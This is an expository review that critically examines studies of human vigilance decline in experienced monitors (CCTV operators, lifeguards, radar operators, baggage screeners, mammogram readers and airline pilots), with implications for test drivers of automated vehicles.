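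Donald's assistants also noted when participants looked away, closed their eyes, fidgeted or stared blankly. She counted a viewer as disengaged when such signs coincided with several minutes without a response. In the first half hour, 12 of the 31 novices and 3 of the 29 specialists disengaged at least once. In the second half hour, 21 novices and 14 specialists did. About half of the specialists never visibly disengaged, compared with less than a quarter of the novices. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014) reports that people who disengaged found fewer targets. This is partly true by definition, since a lack of responses was one of the criteria for disengagement.

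The generalists had spent nearly three years in surveillance, yet their performance declined as steeply as that of students who had never worked in it. If this result is right, an employer learns little from knowing that someone has worked as a monitor, and would learn more by asking what they had to do while watching. Someone who has mostly waited for alarms has had little practice searching a quiet scene.

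### How far to trust the division into specialists and generalists

Donald decided to compare these groups only after seeing her first results. She had set out to test whether flashing up shapes or pictures would help operators find thefts, and it didn't. The 42 operators as a whole also showed no reliable decline over the 90 minutes. She then looked for background characteristics that might explain why their results varied so much. Only age and race were related to how many targets they found; years of surveillance experience and type of training were not. She then asked the six employers what kind of surveillance they did and split the operators accordingly.

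In her favour, she grouped people by where they worked rather than by how well they had done, and she reports comparing the two groups' detections only after she had recruited the students. But she looked for a way to divide the participants because the expected decline had not appeared, and if this division had shown no difference, she could have tried others. A p-value of 0.04 does not account for that, so the result is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

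The split also left only three employers on each side. Pay, supervision, shift patterns and recruitment vary between employers, and any of them could affect how people watch a dull video. With so few employers, one unusually good or bad workplace could account for much of the difference.

She excluded 26 of the 68 operators she tested, nearly all because they raised so many false alarms that they seemed to be guessing. This removed 57 percent of the generalists (17 of 30) but only 24 percent of the specialists (9 of 38), so the 13 generalists who remain may not be typical.

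The test schedule probably favored the students. Most operators took the 90-minute aptitude test on the same day as the video, with half an hour's rest in between, whereas most students did the two on separate days. The operators held up better even though many of them had probably started the video more tired.

### Lifeguards and simulated drownings

Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance*, had 30 people watch an animated pool for an hour a day on nine consecutive days. Ten were experienced lifeguards, averaging more than nine years in the job, ten were novice lifeguards with about two months' experience, and ten had never worked as lifeguards. Every five minutes, 11 times per watch, a swimmer sank without splashing or waving, and participants clicked when they noticed. The number of swimmers (16, 32 or 48) and the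 time a drowning swimmer took to sink (10, 30 or 90 seconds) varied from watch to watch.

The table shows the percentage of drownings that each group detected. The lower figure in each range is usually for the 10-second drownings and the higher one for the 90-second drownings.

| Bathers | Experienced | Novices | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74–87 | 65–75 | 64–73 |
| 32 | 37–56 | 5–22 | 5–20 |
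| 48 | 15–35 | 1–8 | 2–5 |

Experienced lifeguards detected more sinking swimmers than novices in every condition and raised fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling sinking swimmers from the rest. Novices did no better than people with no experience. Detection fell during the hour in all three groups, and the interaction between experience and time was significant (F(20,270) = 4.143, p < 0.001). Sharpe and colleagues conclude that the experienced group maintained its performance for longer.

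But the interaction shows only that the three groups' results followed different patterns across the 11 drownings, which could happen if the experienced group declined less, later or more. When the researchers tested each group separately, time accounted for a larger share of the variation among experienced lifeguards (87 percent, measured by partial eta squared) than among novices (72 percent).

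The likely reason is a floor effect. In six of the nine watches, novices found at most 22 percent of the drownings, and with 48 bathers they found between 1 and 8 percent. Novices who miss nearly every drowning from the start cannot get much worse, while an experienced lifeguard who starts by finding half of them can. The combined curves pool all nine watches, including those in which novices had almost no room to decline, so they are weak evidence of which group was better protected.

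The watches with 16 bathers would make a fairer test, because every group found most of the drownings. Detection on these watches appeared to fall only after about 35 minutes. The experienced lifeguards rated them as very undemanding, between 7 and 11 out of 100, whereas the other two groups gave ratings of around 50. If watching tires people by using up mental resources, experience should protect them most on these watches. Sharpe and colleagues report no separate test of whether it did, but their data are online, so someone else could run one.

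### When the hard cases come late

In every watch, the same drownings happened in the same places at the same times. The fifth always came at 25 minutes. Any difference in detection between early and late drownings could therefore reflect how long people had been watching or how easy the swimmers were to spot.

This affects the comparison between groups as well as the overall decline. Suppose that the early drownings happen close to the viewer and the late ones far away, and that nobody's attention fades. Experienced lifeguards find 80 percent of both kinds, while novices find 80 percent of the near ones and 40 percent of the far ones. The experienced lifeguards would seem perfectly protected from the vigilance decrement, when they are only better at spotting distant swimmers.

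The experienced group's detection rose briefly at the fifth drowning before it fell again, probably because that drowning was easier to recognise, as Sharpe and colleagues suspect. Varying the order of the drownings between viewers would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of time on watch, because each drowning would have come early for some viewers and late for others.

The monitors also watched the same scene for nine days, so anyone who worked out that a swimmer sank every five minutes, or remembered where, could have used this on later days. With only ten people in each group, a few such people could have distorted the curves. Sharpe and colleagues advise caution about their interaction effects because the groups were so small.

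### A larger group of lifeguards

Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, used the same simulated pool with 108 working lifeguards, each of whom did a single one-hour watch. The pool had 32 bathers, and each drowning took 30 seconds. Twenty lifeguards had more than 100 months of experience, 41 had a year or less, and 47 fell in between.

The interaction between experience and time was again significant. Compared with the first drowning, the experienced group did not do significantly worse until the seventh, 35 minutes into the watch, whereas the intermediate group did so at the second, after ten minutes. The novices' hit rate began at about 27 percent and was zero from the sixth drowning onwards. Sharpe and Smith say that detection did not decline among novices, but this again reflects a floor effect, because the novices' hit rate started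 so low that it had little room to fall.

The remaining comparison, between experienced and intermediate lifeguards, is the most useful. The gap between 10 and 35 minutes exaggerates the difference, because a larger group can reveal a smaller decline. Each person either saw or missed a given drowning, so if the true hit rate was 60 percent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would be 11 percentage points for a group of 20 and 7 for a group of 47. Even if two groups declined identically, the larger one would tend to show a significant fall sooner.

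A better reason to think the experienced lifeguards declined less is that time accounted for 21 percent of the variation in their group and 35 percent in the intermediate group. This comparison depends much less on group size, and it suggests that experience gives some protection. But Sharpe and Smith used the same fixed order of drownings, so the late ones may have been the kind that only experienced lifeguards can spot. They also did not record false alarms, because the researcher in the room was too busy to note them. Without those records, there is no way to tell whether the experienced lifeguards became readier to click as the hour went on.

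Sharpe and Smith also tracked where people looked to find out whether experienced lifeguards kept scanning the pool for longer. Intermediate lifeguards and novices made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) by the second drowning. Experienced lifeguards made fewer only from the fifth drowning, which fits a slower decline in attention.

Their other claim about eye movements is unreliable. They write that the experienced lifeguards' fixations stayed equally long throughout the hour, but the statistic they give, a t of 11.9 with 19 degrees of freedom, indicates a very large change. They also say the experienced group's fixations were longer than the novices', but the averages are 2.5 seconds for the experienced group and 3.2 for the novices.

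### Who stays in the job, and who tries

Researchers cannot assign people at random to nine years of lifeguarding, so even an otherwise flawless comparison cannot rule out that the poorer watchers quit. Suppose, using invented figures, an employer takes on 100 monitors. Half lose 10 percentage points over an hour's watch and half lose 30, so the average loss is 20. After five years, 40 of the first group remain but only 10 of the second, because the others found the work unbearable. The remaining 50 lose 14 points on average. The veterans would therefore appear to decline less than the new intake, even though each of them declines as much as on the first day.

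Lifeguarding seems especially prone to this selection effect. Sharpe and colleagues point out that lifeguards usually leave sooner than people in most professions, yet the experienced group in the later study averaged 15 years in the job. These lifeguards are unusual, and they may have stayed partly because they could bear to watch a pool for hours.

An employer hiring people from the same job may not care whether the job improved their vigilance or the less vigilant people quit, since the veterans watch better either way. The difference matters when the experience comes from another activity. Surveillance work may drive out people who can't keep their attention on a quiet screen, but ordinary driving probably doesn't, because people who find it dull still have to get to work. Twenty years of driving may therefore be much weaker evidence of a person's vigilance than ten years in a control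 room.

Motivation is also hard to separate from experience. A professional tested on his own job may feel his competence is at stake, while a student mainly wants to get through the test. The students who described Donald's video as torture may have stopped trying. In some laboratory experiments, incentives reduced or eliminated the decline. Researchers could test the role of motivation by paying both groups for every target they find. If the difference in their rates of decline disappeared, motivation would be the likely explanation.

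None of the comparisons described here used the most convincing design, which would test recruits in their first week and again after a year or two. Researchers would compare how steeply performance declined during the first test in those who later left and those who stayed. If the leavers had declined more steeply, selection would be a factor. If the stayers declined less on the second test than on the first, the job itself would be a better explanation, provided that a similar group outside the job had not improved just as much from taking the test twice.

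### Experience of watching and experience of the scene

Experienced monitors may have spent years watching screens or pools, or they may know a lot about what happens there. Lifeguards usually have both kinds of experience, which is one reason the lifeguard studies can't show which kind helps.

Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, compared 84 soldiers who monitored security cameras as part of their duties, but had little training in it, with 87 students and university staff who had never monitored cameras. Participants watched footage of an alleyway for either 2 or 43 minutes and described anything suspicious aloud. Near the end, four people quarrelled, made what looked like a drug deal, and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the background for nine seconds. Some participants saw her leave a suspicious parcel, while others saw her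 in a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder.

Two thirds of participants failed to report her correctly afterwards, even though all 20 people in a pilot study had spotted her when told to look. Neither experience nor the length of the watch made a significant difference. The table shows the percentage who missed her.

| | Parcel, 2 minutes | Parcel, 43 minutes | Pirate, 2 minutes | Pirate, 43 minutes |
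|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 57 | 64 | 71 | 80 |
| Novices | 59 | 41 | 73 | 91 |

The experiment could have detected only an enormous difference between soldiers and novices in how misses changed with a longer watch, because each participant had only one chance to notice the woman and about 20 people took part in each condition. With the parcel, misses rose by 7 points among soldiers after the longer watch and fell by 18 among novices, which suggests that experience did harm. With the pirate, misses rose by 9 points among soldiers and 18 among novices, which suggests that it helped. Both results are weak evidence, since the standard error of the difference between the groups' changes is about 20 points for the parcel and 18 for the pirate.

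It was also an odd test of vigilance. Näsholm and colleagues acknowledge that participants' attention may have drifted during the quiet 42 minutes and recovered when the quarrel began, half a minute before the woman appeared. Participants mostly missed her because they were busy watching other people, which can happen as easily early in a watch as late.

The soldiers had less monitoring experience than their years of service suggest. They had been monitoring cameras for five years on average, but only for an estimated four to eight hours a month. Using the lower figure, Näsholm and colleagues put their average total at 250 hours, which a full-time operator would reach in under two months. Job titles and employment dates can also overstate how much monitoring someone has done.

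Näsholm and colleagues suggest that the soldiers had the wrong kind of experience. Watching military sites may teach people what to look for there but help little when they watch an alleyway. They contrast their result with a study that used the well-known film in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game. People who had played basketball for more than ten years noticed the gorilla more often than people new to the game. Expertise helped radiologists less in another experiment, in which researchers hid a picture of a gorilla in lung scans. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists missed it, as did all the observers without their training.

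The comparisons suggest that experience protects monitors best when it has taught them what to look for. The controllers faced signals that no real aircraft would produce, and their performance declined as much as the students' did. The generalists were used to watching for large movements and alarms, and their performance declined too. The specialists had never seen the inside of a diamond plant, but they were used to looking for small, furtive movements, and they kept finding them. However, this pattern comes from a few small studies that differed in nearly everything else, and the one supporting study that compared different kinds of monitors used groups defined after the fact.

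An experienced driver who becomes a test driver would have the opposite background to the soldiers, because he knows the road very well but has only ever watched it while driving. Of the people in these studies, the basketball players are most like him, since they knew the game from playing it and had no special practice in monitoring films of it. Their knowledge helped them notice something unexpected, but the film lasts 75 seconds, which is far too short to show whether they would still have noticed it after an hour.

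## Working radar operators and baggage screeners measured over time

Almost everyone in those comparisons was watching staged events and knew that researchers were testing them. In 1987 the human factors researcher Robert Mackie argued that such results are a poor guide to real jobs because working monitors, unlike laboratory subjects, know their signals well, face consequences for a miss, and have more varied work than watching a pointer go round a dial. If Mackie was right, performance should decline less on the job than in experiments, or not at all.

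Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but counted only four that measured it in real work. Two studied radar operators, one baggage screeners, and one breast cancer screening. Real targets are so rare in these jobs that researchers need either very large samples or a way to plant extra targets without disturbing the work.

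### Radar operators at North Bay

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, has a centre in North Bay, Ontario, that identifies every aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Surveillance operators there must first notice each aircraft on a console that shows radar returns and the signals that aircraft transmit about themselves. Pigeau and colleagues (1995), in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, measured how long this took. The operators showed a vigilance decrement, but a weaker one than laboratory studies report. The decrement was worst on the midnight shift, and detection times also depended on which area an operator covered.

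This partly supports Mackie. The decline was smaller at work, but professionals still showed one. It is unclear why it was smaller, because the comparison is with other people doing other tasks, not with beginners at the same consoles. Gawron writes that wartime radar operators' performance declined most when signals were brief, rare, faint and simple. An aircraft crossing a sector presumably stays on the screen for some time, so an operator who misses it at first can still find it later. That would reduce the decline for beginners too.

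The midnight shift is a reason not to rely on experience, since night operators presumably had much the same training as their daytime colleagues. Sleepiness adds to any effect of the watch itself. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) gave 17 working controllers a three-minute test before, during and after their shifts. The controllers felt sleepier on night shifts, and by the end of a shift they responded more slowly and had more lapses, though they still missed very few signals.

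Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count two radar studies. They say that one of them, which had 16 operators and mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic, found no decrement. If this is the North Bay study, their description contradicts the conclusion that Pigeau and colleagues published. If it is a different study, then radar operators' performance declined in one study and held steady in the other.

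### Planted threats at the airport

Hardly any passengers carry a bomb, so an airport can't work out a screener's hit rate from real threats. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it like any other threat, and the system then reveals that it was fictional and records whether the screener caught it. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), about 1 to 4 percent of bags have a planted threat.

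Airports use threat image projection to keep screeners in practice as well as to measure them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it gives screeners the regular feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate on the projected threats falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine.

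The planted images are not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and about a third showed either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Most of these were threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65 percent of which had at least one of these problems, compared with 8 percent of threats projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score well without being any better at finding a real gun, and long-serving screeners seem likely to have learned them. Tired screeners may also still catch flawed images, which would make performance look steadier over a session than it is.

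Employers can use planted threats to identify good screeners, but would struggle to measure how fast one screener's performance declines, because even when the images are good, there are too few of them. Buser recommends around 100 planted threats per screener for a reasonably reliable hit rate. Comparing someone's first 20 minutes with their third 20 minutes would take at least that many in each period. In a four-month field study she led, screeners working long sessions encountered an average of 287 in total.

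### Long sessions with simulated bags

Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, analysed the longest of these sessions. Sixty-six working screeners judged simulated X-ray images without a break for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. As time went on, they caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms. False alarms had fallen by the second hour, but the drop in hits was not statistically reliable until the third. A′, a measure of sensitivity like d′, did not change reliably. Ghylin and colleagues conclude that the screeners' criterion had shifted, making them less willing to report a threat.

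Nobody outside the project can tell how large the decline was, because the published hit and false alarm rates are multiplied by an arbitrary number for security reasons. The data also came in one-hour blocks, which would hide most of any decline in the first 20 minutes.

Ghylin and colleagues split the time spent on each image into searching and everything else, such as deciding what an object is. After the first hour, screeners searched for less time, but once they had found a real threat, they took as long as before to recognise and report it. Shorter searches may therefore be another explanation for the falling hit and false alarm rates. Someone who gives each bag four seconds instead of six will find fewer guns, and also fewer hairdryers that look like guns, even if they judge every object they find as before.

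Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading model of visual search that separates these two changes. In the model, the searcher has one threshold for calling an object a target and another for giving up the search. Either threshold can move during a session, and hit and false alarm rates alone are not enough to tell which one moved. The remedies differ because a supervisor could tell a screener to report doubtful objects more readily, but that would not help with objects the screener never looked at.

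A shorter experiment gives better evidence that screeners can maintain their ability to tell threats from harmless bags. In 2020, Buser and two colleagues had professional screeners judge simulated bags for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Both groups maintained this ability for the full hour, and the breaks did not affect it. The screeners got faster throughout, and their false alarms fell between the first and second 20 minutes, which again suggests a change in how readily they reported threats. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

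The experiment is also more careful about measuring sensitivity. The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence from targets varies as much as the evidence from harmless events. In X-ray images it varies more, perhaps because a threat can be anything from an obvious pistol to a few wires behind a laptop. Buser therefore recommends another measure:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread of the evidence from bags with threats. When the two spreads are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. For X-ray images, recent studies put s at about 0.6.

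The choice can change the conclusion. The table shows a hypothetical screener who becomes stricter during a session, with two possible hit rates at the end.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 2.19 |
| Later: only stricter | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 2.19 |
| Later: stricter and less able | 0.67 | 0.03 | 2.32 | 1.90 |

d′ rises when the screener has only become stricter, as if he had improved, and stays the same when he has also lost some ability. A researcher relying on d′ would then wrongly report that his sensitivity was unchanged. Ghylin and colleagues used A′, and Buser notes that several studies have questioned both measures for X-ray images. Ghylin's finding that sensitivity did not decline over four hours is therefore less secure than Buser's finding that it did not decline over one hour.

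Inspectors in other trades don't follow a single pattern either. Ghylin and colleagues cite a four-hour field test in which people checked metal for hidden cracks and took breaks when they chose. Their hits and false alarms didn't change over the session. Trained inspectors who looked for cracks with fluorescent dye found fewer as time went on. When people with industrial experience did the same task in a laboratory, their detection held steady, which is the opposite of what Mackie would predict. An expert spotting weeds from a helicopter did almost 50 percent worse in the afternoon than in the morning. All of these people had training, so training alone doesn't determine whether performance declines.

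### Screeners at a working airport

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) measured how well screeners at an airport detected planted threats over periods of up to 30 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. The hit rate stayed stable when screeners judged 5.4 images a minute or fewer. When they worked faster, it fell from 94 percent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30, so they were missing about twice as many planted threats by the end.

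European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray machine before they must take a break or change tasks. Buser and colleagues got permission to try longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or to keep to the usual 20. They analyzed data from the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the long-session group and 19 in the 20-minute group. Together, these screeners judged 436,512 images of real cabin baggage from a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

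The two groups had almost the same average hit rate, 85.5 percent with long sessions and 85.7 percent with short ones. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell at high load (many images judged per minute) but did not fall reliably at low or average load.

The text of the paper is missing a minus sign, which reverses this result. It gives the coefficient for the interaction between time and load as +0.140, which would mean that hits fell over time when screeners had little to do and rose when they were busy. But the results table gives the same effect as an odds ratio of 0.869, whose natural logarithm is −0.140. The confidence interval in the table, from 0.802 to 0.942, is entirely below 1, and the graph shows the hit rate dropping only at high load.

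With the sign corrected, the published coefficients give the following hit rates for a typical screener in the early afternoon. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time into a session, and "low" and "high" load mean one standard deviation below and above the average load.

| Load | Hit rate early (%) | Hit rate late (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87 | 88 |
| Average | 87 | 85 |
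| High | 87 | 81 |

The coefficient's sign also matters for theory. If monotony caused the decline, screeners' performance should have fallen most when they had little to do, as the misprinted coefficient would suggest. The actual result fits the resource depletion account better, but only partly, because the screeners also got faster and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand. People short of mental resources should slow down, or at least have no reason to speed up. Buser and colleagues prefer a theory Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which people protect their resources by spending less time on each image and saying "nothing there" more often. They do this most when there are many images to check.

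The decline at high load may come from screeners hurrying rather than having too much to do. The researchers measured load as the number of images each screener had judged per minute since the start of the session, which depends partly on how many bags arrive and partly on how fast the screener works. A screener who starts to rush therefore raises the measured load.

The long sessions may also overstate how well screeners perform late in the hour. The researchers told screeners to stop early if they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and the screeners ended 129 of the 1,170 long sessions for their own reasons. Data from the last minutes of the hour therefore come disproportionately from sessions in which the screener still felt fresh.

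Screeners in the long sessions averaged roughly seven images a minute, judging by their average session length and number of images, and their performance held steady. At the other airport, Meuter and Lacherez saw a decline above 5.4 images a minute. Differences in equipment, baggage or surroundings could explain this, and they make it risky to assume that a workload that is safe in one workplace will be safe in another. It is riskier still to assume that a test driver will stay vigilant because his workload is low, since a driver in a car that works well may have nothing to decide for an hour, while a screener on a quiet shift still has to make a decision about every bag.

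### A million mammograms

By far the largest samples come from breast cancer screening. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They read in batches of about 35 women and find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. In an early analysis of seven readers and more than 170,000 cases, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found that readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten.

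If both readers of a batch of mammograms become less accurate as they go, and they read in the same order, they will both be least accurate on the women at the end. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it helped to have the second reader go through the batch backwards, in a trial with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. Reversing the order made no difference to detection, with cancers found in 0.88 percent of women, against 0.87 percent when both readers used the same order. Individual readers were also about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first, but the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4 percent at the first case to 4.6 percent at the fortieth.

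Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so a 2024 study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers this meant over two hours. The share of cancers detected did not fall significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Healthy women were less likely to be called back, and the researchers conclude that readers improve as they go on.

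The reversed batches make this unusually good evidence because one reader's early cases were the other's late ones. Recalls fell with time in both orders, so the fall can't have come from easier cases at the end. The lifeguard studies lacked this check because the same drownings always came late. People who chose long sessions might also have been faster readers who recalled fewer women, so the researchers compared sessions of similar length and found the same pattern.

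But the claim that detection did not decline is weaker than a sample of a million women suggests, because only the few with cancer count towards it. With each further five women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to an estimated fall of about 8 percent, with an interval from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 3 percent.

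Read this way, the English result is also close to a Norwegian one that seems to contradict it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women in Norway, in which detections fell by a small but statistically significant 5 percent over the first 100 cases. The English figures imply a fall of about 4 percent over the same number of cases. The best estimates are nearly identical, although only the Norwegian study reports a decrement. The Norwegian radiologists also made 19 percent fewer needless recalls by that point, so they became stricter, as the English readers did.

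Becoming stricter can do little harm if a reader starts out very lenient. English breast-screening readers begin a session by recalling almost five women in every hundred, many of them with only faint signs of anything wrong. If they then stop recalling the women with the faintest signs, they spare many healthy women a recall and miss few cancers. Someone who already reports only the clear cases would miss real targets by making the same shift. A test driver who seldom intervenes may be in that position from the start.

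These results fit Mackie's argument fairly well. After two hours of real work, these readers had lost at most a modest share of their detections, and possibly none. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further than Mackie and contends that researchers create the decrement through the conditions in which they measure it. The North Bay operators and the busy screeners are evidence against that claim, because their performance did decline, though the decline was small or limited to some conditions.

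A mammogram also stays in view until the reader has finished with it, which may matter as much as the reader's training. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, distinguish baggage screening from classic vigilance tasks in the same way. In a classic task, the target appears and disappears whether or not the observer is watching, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it for good. A bag stays on the screen until the officer moves the belt, so an officer whose attention lapses for two seconds can look again. Mammogram readers can also choose when to rest. A test driver has neither advantage, because he must react at once if the car begins to steer towards a cyclist.

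### Nobody tested years of service

None of these studies reports whether long-serving monitors decline less than newer ones. The trained people they measured declined a little or held steady, but the results don't show whether experience was the reason. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest in their 2016 paper that their experienced readers might be less prone to a decrement, and cite a finding about experienced camera operators in support. They did not test the idea, and every reader in the trial was already qualified and had to examine at least 5,000 cases a year.

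Buser and colleagues report their screeners' average length of service, 3.7 years in the long-session group and 2.8 in the other, but didn't include it in their model. Including it would probably have shown little about its effect because, however many images they collected, the long-session group had only 22 people, most with between two and five years in the job. Differences between individual screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, load, date and hour of day combined. Experience might explain some of those differences, but so might eyesight, aptitude or motivation.

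In a 2019 experiment that Buser and colleagues cite, novices inspected X-ray images for an hour and performed equally well whether they had ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks, or breaks whenever they liked. Professional screeners in the 2020 experiment were also unaffected by whether they had breaks. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because all the novices were allowed breaks, but they give no sign that it takes years of practice to get through an hour of this task.

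The data to test whether experience protects monitors may already exist. Speed and colleagues had 187 American security officers, with an average of seven years in the job, judge simulated bags for two hours without a break. They planned to estimate a separate slope for each officer, which a study of experience needs, but their presentation gives no results. The English breast-screening records cover 360 readers, and adding years of practice to the analysis would show whether experienced readers' detections decline less late in a session. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of short and long batches in organised screening, lists experience among the factors researchers expect to matter, but describes evidence on their relative importance as sparse. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, since people whose performance declines quickly may have left the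 job.

### Professionals miss rare targets too

Better evidence exists on whether training protects monitors from another effect, in which they miss targets because targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage task, people missed threats four times as often when 1 percent of bags contained one as when half did. Caruso and colleagues write that changes in prevalence alone have raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent across many tasks. The main cause is that people require stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items changes little.

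Professionals also miss targets more often when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found this in newly trained airport security officers, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* cites similar evidence that radiologists may miss rare lesions more often than common ones. Rarity lowers overall detection more than it speeds the decline in detection over time, and years in a job with few targets may well make the problem worse.

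Wolfe and colleagues also tried a remedy in which people screened a short burst of bags where threats were common, were told after each bag whether they had been right, and then returned to bags where threats were rare. For a while afterwards, they remained more willing to report threats. The burst worked by making them expect more threats than there were, the same misjudgement that steepened the decline in Colquhoun and Baddeley's practice experiment. This expectation raises the hit rate at first, and then presumably wears off.

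Feedback slowed the vigilance decrement in laboratory experiments, but it can also make people less willing to report rare targets. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for diseased blood cells. When diseased cells were rare, both novices and experts became stricter about reporting them if they received feedback after every image, but neither group shifted significantly without it. Song and Wolfe found the same with road hazards, where people became too reluctant to report rare hazards only if they received feedback.

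Threat image projection avoids this trap because it supplies targets as well as feedback. In the field study by Buser and colleagues, a screener in a long session saw a planted threat about once every six or seven minutes, which is often enough to keep a real threat from seeming impossible. The system reveals each miss immediately, and too many misses lead to retraining. When such screeners maintain their performance for an hour, they do so with this help. Planting targets isn't necessarily the best safeguard, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each mammogram.

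A test driver has only part of this arrangement. He gets feedback many times an hour, because each time the car properly handles a parked van or a pedestrian at the kerb, he learns that he didn't need to act. But nobody plants errors for him to catch, and he seldom hears about the ones he misses. If the road hazard experiments are a fair guide, this feedback could make him more reluctant to intervene, however many years he drove before he took the job.

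## Airline pilots and air traffic controllers supervising automation

Airline pilots, like test drivers, spend much of their time watching a machine that is nearly always right, whereas screeners and mammogram readers judge every image themselves. Pilots may stop checking the machine because they have been watching for too long or because they have learned that checking seldom reveals an error. Researchers have found the second problem in professional pilots and controllers, but they know less about the first because most of their simulator sessions were short.

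### Sixteen airline pilots in a simulator

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so busy with a burned-out landing-gear light that they didn't notice their aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by dividing the work in the cockpit. The "pilot flying" operates the controls, while the "pilot monitoring" watches for problems and calls out certain altitudes during climbs and descents. Poor monitoring continued to cause crashes. Before a 2013 crash in San Francisco, none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that their speed had become unsafe, although an instrument in front of them showed it.

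Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested how well experienced pilots monitor a flight. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. In a full-motion simulator at NASA, each pilot monitored three descents, averaging 16.5 minutes each, while a colleague working for the researchers flew. Each descent required three altitude callouts. Two of the descents were arrivals, which follow a published series of altitudes, so pilots must start watching for the next callout as soon as they make one. The third was an approach, in which air traffic control assigns altitudes during the descent, leaving gaps when no callout is pending. About every two minutes, a researcher sitting behind the pilots asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

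Experimenter error invalidated two of the 144 callouts. The pilots missed 35 of the remaining 142, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine.

The pilots made 82 percent of callouts (93 of 113) when they had nothing else to do, but only 42 percent (11 of 26) when they were talking or operating equipment as the callout came due. Most of these interruptions were ordinary parts of the job, such as answering air traffic control. However, the interruptions don't account for most of the misses. If the pilots had made 82 percent of all 142 callouts, they would still have missed about 25.

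At 114 of 318 probes (36 percent), the pilots also said they were thinking about something other than the flight. The share was about 43 percent during breaks between callouts and 30 percent when a callout was coming up, so they seem to have had only limited control over when their minds wandered.

It is harder to show that wandering thoughts caused the misses. Casner and Schooler looked at the next probe after each callout, because probing pilots when the callout was due might have reminded them to make it. The table shows how many callouts pilots made, leaving out those that came due while they were busy.

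| | Next probe: thinking about the flight | Next probe: thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 53 of 58 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach | 16 of 23 (70%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

On arrivals, pilots whose minds were wandering when probed had missed more callouts. On the approach, they had missed fewer, probably because pilots there often get a break after making a callout, which lets them relax and their minds wander. Probes that came after callouts can't show whether mind wandering caused the misses on arrivals either, and probes that came before callouts did not predict whether pilots would make them. Pilots who were neither busy nor, by their own account, distracted still missed 12 of 81 callouts.

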